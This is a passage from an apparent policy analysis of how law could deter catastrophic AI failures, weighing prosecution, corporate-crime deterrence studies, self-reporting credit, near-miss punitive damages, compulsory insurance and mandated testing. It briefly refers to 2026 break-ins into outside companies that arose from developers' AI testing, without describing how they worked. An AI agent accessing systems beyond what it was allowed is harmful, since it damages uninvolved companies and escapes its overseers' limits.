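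But the strength of the threat depends on the chance of conviction. Suppose the head of the developer in the example believes that a catastrophe would certainly send her to prison. Her risk of prison is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the precaution would reduce it to 1 in 2,000. If she thinks she would have only a 1 in 20 chance of being convicted after a catastrophe, her risk starts at 1 in 20,000 and the precaution reduces it to 1 in 40,000. She may well worry more about losing her job if the company falls behind its competitors.

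One in twenty may be too high an estimate for a failure that nobody intended. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even if he meant no harm. That is a fair description of civil law, which has long made keepers of wild animals pay for injuries without proof of intent. The federal hacking statute, however, requires intentional access. Prison is a credible threat to executives who lie about safety, but much less so to those who are only careless.

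Cases also take a long time. BP reached its main civil settlement more than five years after the Gulf explosion, and the Boeing charge ended seven years after the first crash. A developer could replace its models several times in that period, so a verdict might have little bearing on the systems in use by then.

Some harms also cannot be repaired. After-the-fact enforcement works well where accidents are frequent and limited, because other companies learn from each case what to avoid. If a failure killed hundreds of thousands of people, other companies would learn from it too late, and the lesson would not make up for the deaths.

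The argument that officials know too little to write good rules is still a good one, but it is stronger against some rules than others. Officials would need to know far more to prescribe how a developer should train a model safely than to require developers to report break-ins within a month or let outsiders test a model before release.

### Whether punishment deters companies

Both sides assume that companies respond to the threat of punishment, but the evidence for this is weak. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 58 studies of ways to deter corporate crime and calculated 80 effect sizes, which measure how strongly a deterrent such as a fine or an inspection is associated with less offending.

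Their paper followed a larger review, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*. Some of the studies it covered were experiments, including surveys that asked people how they would behave in an imagined situation. Others compared offending before and after a policy change, or looked for correlations in official records. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a page on CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's site for rating crime policies, used the 2014 review to assess the effect on companies.

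| Approach | Simpson and colleagues, 106 studies | CrimeSolutions, companies only | Schell-Busey and colleagues, 58 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Modest effect on companies | No significant effect (5 studies) | No significant effect on companies |
| Punishment, such as fines or prosecution | Few significant effects | No significant effect (10 studies) | No significant effect on companies |
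| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Modest effect on individuals, mixed effect on companies | No effect (18 studies) | Significant effect on companies, but not in every type of study |
| Several approaches together | Small but consistent effect on both | Not rated separately | Significant and consistent effect on both |

CrimeSolutions rates these strategies as "Ineffective" overall. The rating raises doubts about the department's reliance on prosecution, but it doesn't favor regulation either, because it covers inspections as well as fines.

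The 2014 review found more support for punishment in studies that compared companies at a single point in time, where sanctions were associated with significantly less financial and environmental crime. But weaker research tended to produce stronger results, and studies that did not control for other influences found more deterrence from punishment than those that did. Simpson and colleagues suggest that some of the deterrence found in such studies may come from the bad publicity around a prosecution rather than the prosecution itself.

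The apparent success of regulation in the 2016 paper also deserves some caution. 3ie, an organisation that grades research reviews, has low confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues and high confidence in the one by Simpson and colleagues, which found mixed effects on companies. Members of the same team later used their own data to argue that pooling studies is problematic when the subject is defined as loosely as corporate crime, which can include anything from running a price-fixing cartel to filing a form late (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018, *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*).

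Later work has mostly reached similar conclusions. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, reports that financial penalties seem to work only briefly and only when they are very high. It also finds that new laws alone are ineffective and that criminal sanctions such as imprisonment work inconsistently. If that is right, the default maximum fine of $500,000 would not deter a large developer, but a fine of twice the losses might.

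The evidence is weak partly because researchers have few criminal sanctions against companies to study. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time and found that many companies offend occasionally, while others offend often or not at all. But companies rarely face criminal sanctions. The United States also has no national database of corporate crime, and funders have preferred research on street crime (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020), in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*).

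The research also covers fields quite different from AI. Nearly half of the effect sizes in the 2014 review came from environmental offences, while 7% concerned workplace safety and less than 1% consumer safety. A prison sentence for an AI executive might still deter others, but there is no good evidence that it would. The best-supported approach is to use inspections and penalties together.

### Whether prosecution would silence developers

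Outsiders know about the 2026 break-ins largely because the developers disclosed them. The two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing and might never have found out if the company had kept quiet.

A developer that expects prosecution has a reason to keep quiet. Under current law the risk of prosecution for an accidental break-in is low, so developers' candour in 2026 is weak evidence of what they would do under a tougher law. If Congress made reckless testing a crime, OpenAI's own account of the warnings it received would be useful evidence for prosecutors.

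The department's usual answer is to offer credit for self-reporting. Its value depends on how likely the secret is to come out. Take the earlier example of a $100 million base fine, and assume that prosecutors could convict the company either way. With full credit for its compliance programme and for reporting, the company faces a recommended fine of $5 million to $20 million. With no credit, it faces $100 million to $200 million, but only if somebody finds out:

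- with a 10% chance of discovery, silence costs an average of $10 million to $20 million, about the same as reporting
- with a 2% chance, silence costs an average of $2 million to $4 million, much less than reporting

So credit for self-reporting works best when the company would probably have been caught anyway, and worst when the victim has noticed nothing. Prosecutors can strengthen the incentive by declining to charge a company that comes forward, but they cannot protect it from lawsuits or from losing customers.

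The department has had more success against price-fixing cartels, where the first member to confess can avoid prosecution altogether. Each member has to worry that another will confess first. A developer that discovers a break-in from its own logs is not competing with other offenders to confess first. But its employees might report the break-in, particularly if they can earn a reward for doing so, and so might the outside company that ran the test.

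A compulsory reporting law would change developers' incentives by making it an offence to stay silent. Congress could also protect developers from prosecution for carelessness they promptly report. Aviation has a limited version of this protection, under which pilots who unintentionally break a rule can generally avoid an FAA penalty if they report it within ten days to a system run by NASA. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

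A similar rule for AI would sometimes excuse a developer that had ignored clear warnings, which would be hard to defend if people had died. Limiting the protection to incidents that caused no serious injury would avoid most of that problem and still cover the incidents that developers can most easily hide.

### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have caused an enormous one. Developers would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe bankrupted them.

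Suppose the developer in the $5 trillion example also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a near miss, which causes $10 million of damage and has the same underlying cause as the catastrophe. If the catastrophe happened, the developer could pay $500 billion and would leave $4.5 trillion unpaid. The unpaid part amounts to an expected $4.5 billion a year. To collect that sum from near misses, courts would have to charge $45 billion for each one:

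- near misses: 1 in 10 × $45 billion = $4.5 billion a year
- the catastrophe itself: 1 in 1,000 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion a year

The developer now expects to pay $5 billion a year, which equals the expected harm to society. If the $2 billion precaution halves the chance of both events, it cuts the developer's expected payments by $2.5 billion, so the developer has a good reason to buy it.

The right award is hard to determine. If jurors thought the catastrophe ten times less likely, the award would fall to $4.5 billion, and neither side could prove which figure was correct. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and $45 billion is 4,500 times the $10 million in damage. The Court allows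 judges to consider potential harm as well as actual harm, but mainly potential harm to the plaintiff. Weil's proposal would therefore require a considerable change in the law.

Near-miss damages would also depend on victims choosing to sue. Hugging Face, the victim of the clearest near miss so far, ruled out legal action for now. Developers would have a much stronger incentive to hide incidents than under criminal law, because telling an unsuspecting company about a break-in might hand it a claim worth billions. Near-miss damages would work much better alongside a duty to report incidents.

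### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. A sensible insurer charges careful customers less, so precautions would save a developer some money every year, before any disaster. But as Shavell explains, this works only if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is. Otherwise insurance weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the accident. An insurer would therefore need to inspect models and test results much as a regulator would, but with its own money at stake.

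The size of the policy matters too. If the developer in the example had to buy $100 billion of cover, its incentives would hardly change, because it could already have paid $100 billion itself. No insurer could pay a claim for the full $5 trillion, although a policy that large would work in theory. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, taking the precaution would cut the developer's premium from $5 billion a year to $2.5 billion.

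Nuclear power shows roughly what is feasible. Congress requires the owners of American reactors to buy private insurance and to share the cost of a serious accident at any of the reactors. The insurance and shared payments together provide around $16 billion, about 0.3% of $5 trillion, and the law caps the owners' liability at that amount.

Compulsory insurance would work better for small developers. A start-up worth $50 million could release an agent capable of causing $1 billion in damage. If the start-up had to insure against that much damage, an insurer with a financial interest in the agent's safety would have to examine it before release.

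A tax could have a similar effect without an insurer. The government would charge developers for the expected harm from their models and charge less to those that took precautions. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, favours using liability as fully as possible and adding a tax only to make up for injurers who escape lawsuits. Officials would have to estimate the expected harm themselves, which is a serious weakness because estimates of catastrophic AI risk vary widely.

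### Advance duties that prosecutors enforce

A more conventional compromise is to require specific precautions and punish developers that skip them, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Clean Water Act works partly this way, since factories need permits to discharge waste and can be prosecuted for violating them. The testing bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would apply the same idea to AI, and the civil and criminal liability the senators called for on 30 September could accompany it.

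This approach avoids the judgment-proof problem because the penalty does not have to match the size of the catastrophe. Suppose the law requires the $2 billion precaution, inspectors have a 50% chance each year of noticing that it is missing, and the penalty is $5 billion. Skipping the precaution then costs the developer an average of $2.5 billion a year, so complying is cheaper. The threat is credible because the developer can easily afford the penalty. A fine of $1 million a day would be too small, at only $365 million a year.

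The mental state would also be easier to prove, because prosecutors would only have to show that the responsible executive knew the company had skipped a required test.

The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that where innovation brings wide benefits to society, the government should sometimes set safety standards in advance and protect companies that meet them from lawsuits. In other situations, they think meeting the standard should only reduce the penalty. Fear of litigation would then be less likely to deter companies from developing useful products.

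Fully protecting AI developers that meet a standard would be risky, because they would have no financial reason to fix a danger that the standard had missed. It would also face political opposition. According to Tucker, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed it. Reducing the penalty is better while officials are still learning which precautions work. A developer that passed every required test but ignored its own engineers' warnings would still face a penalty for the resulting harm.
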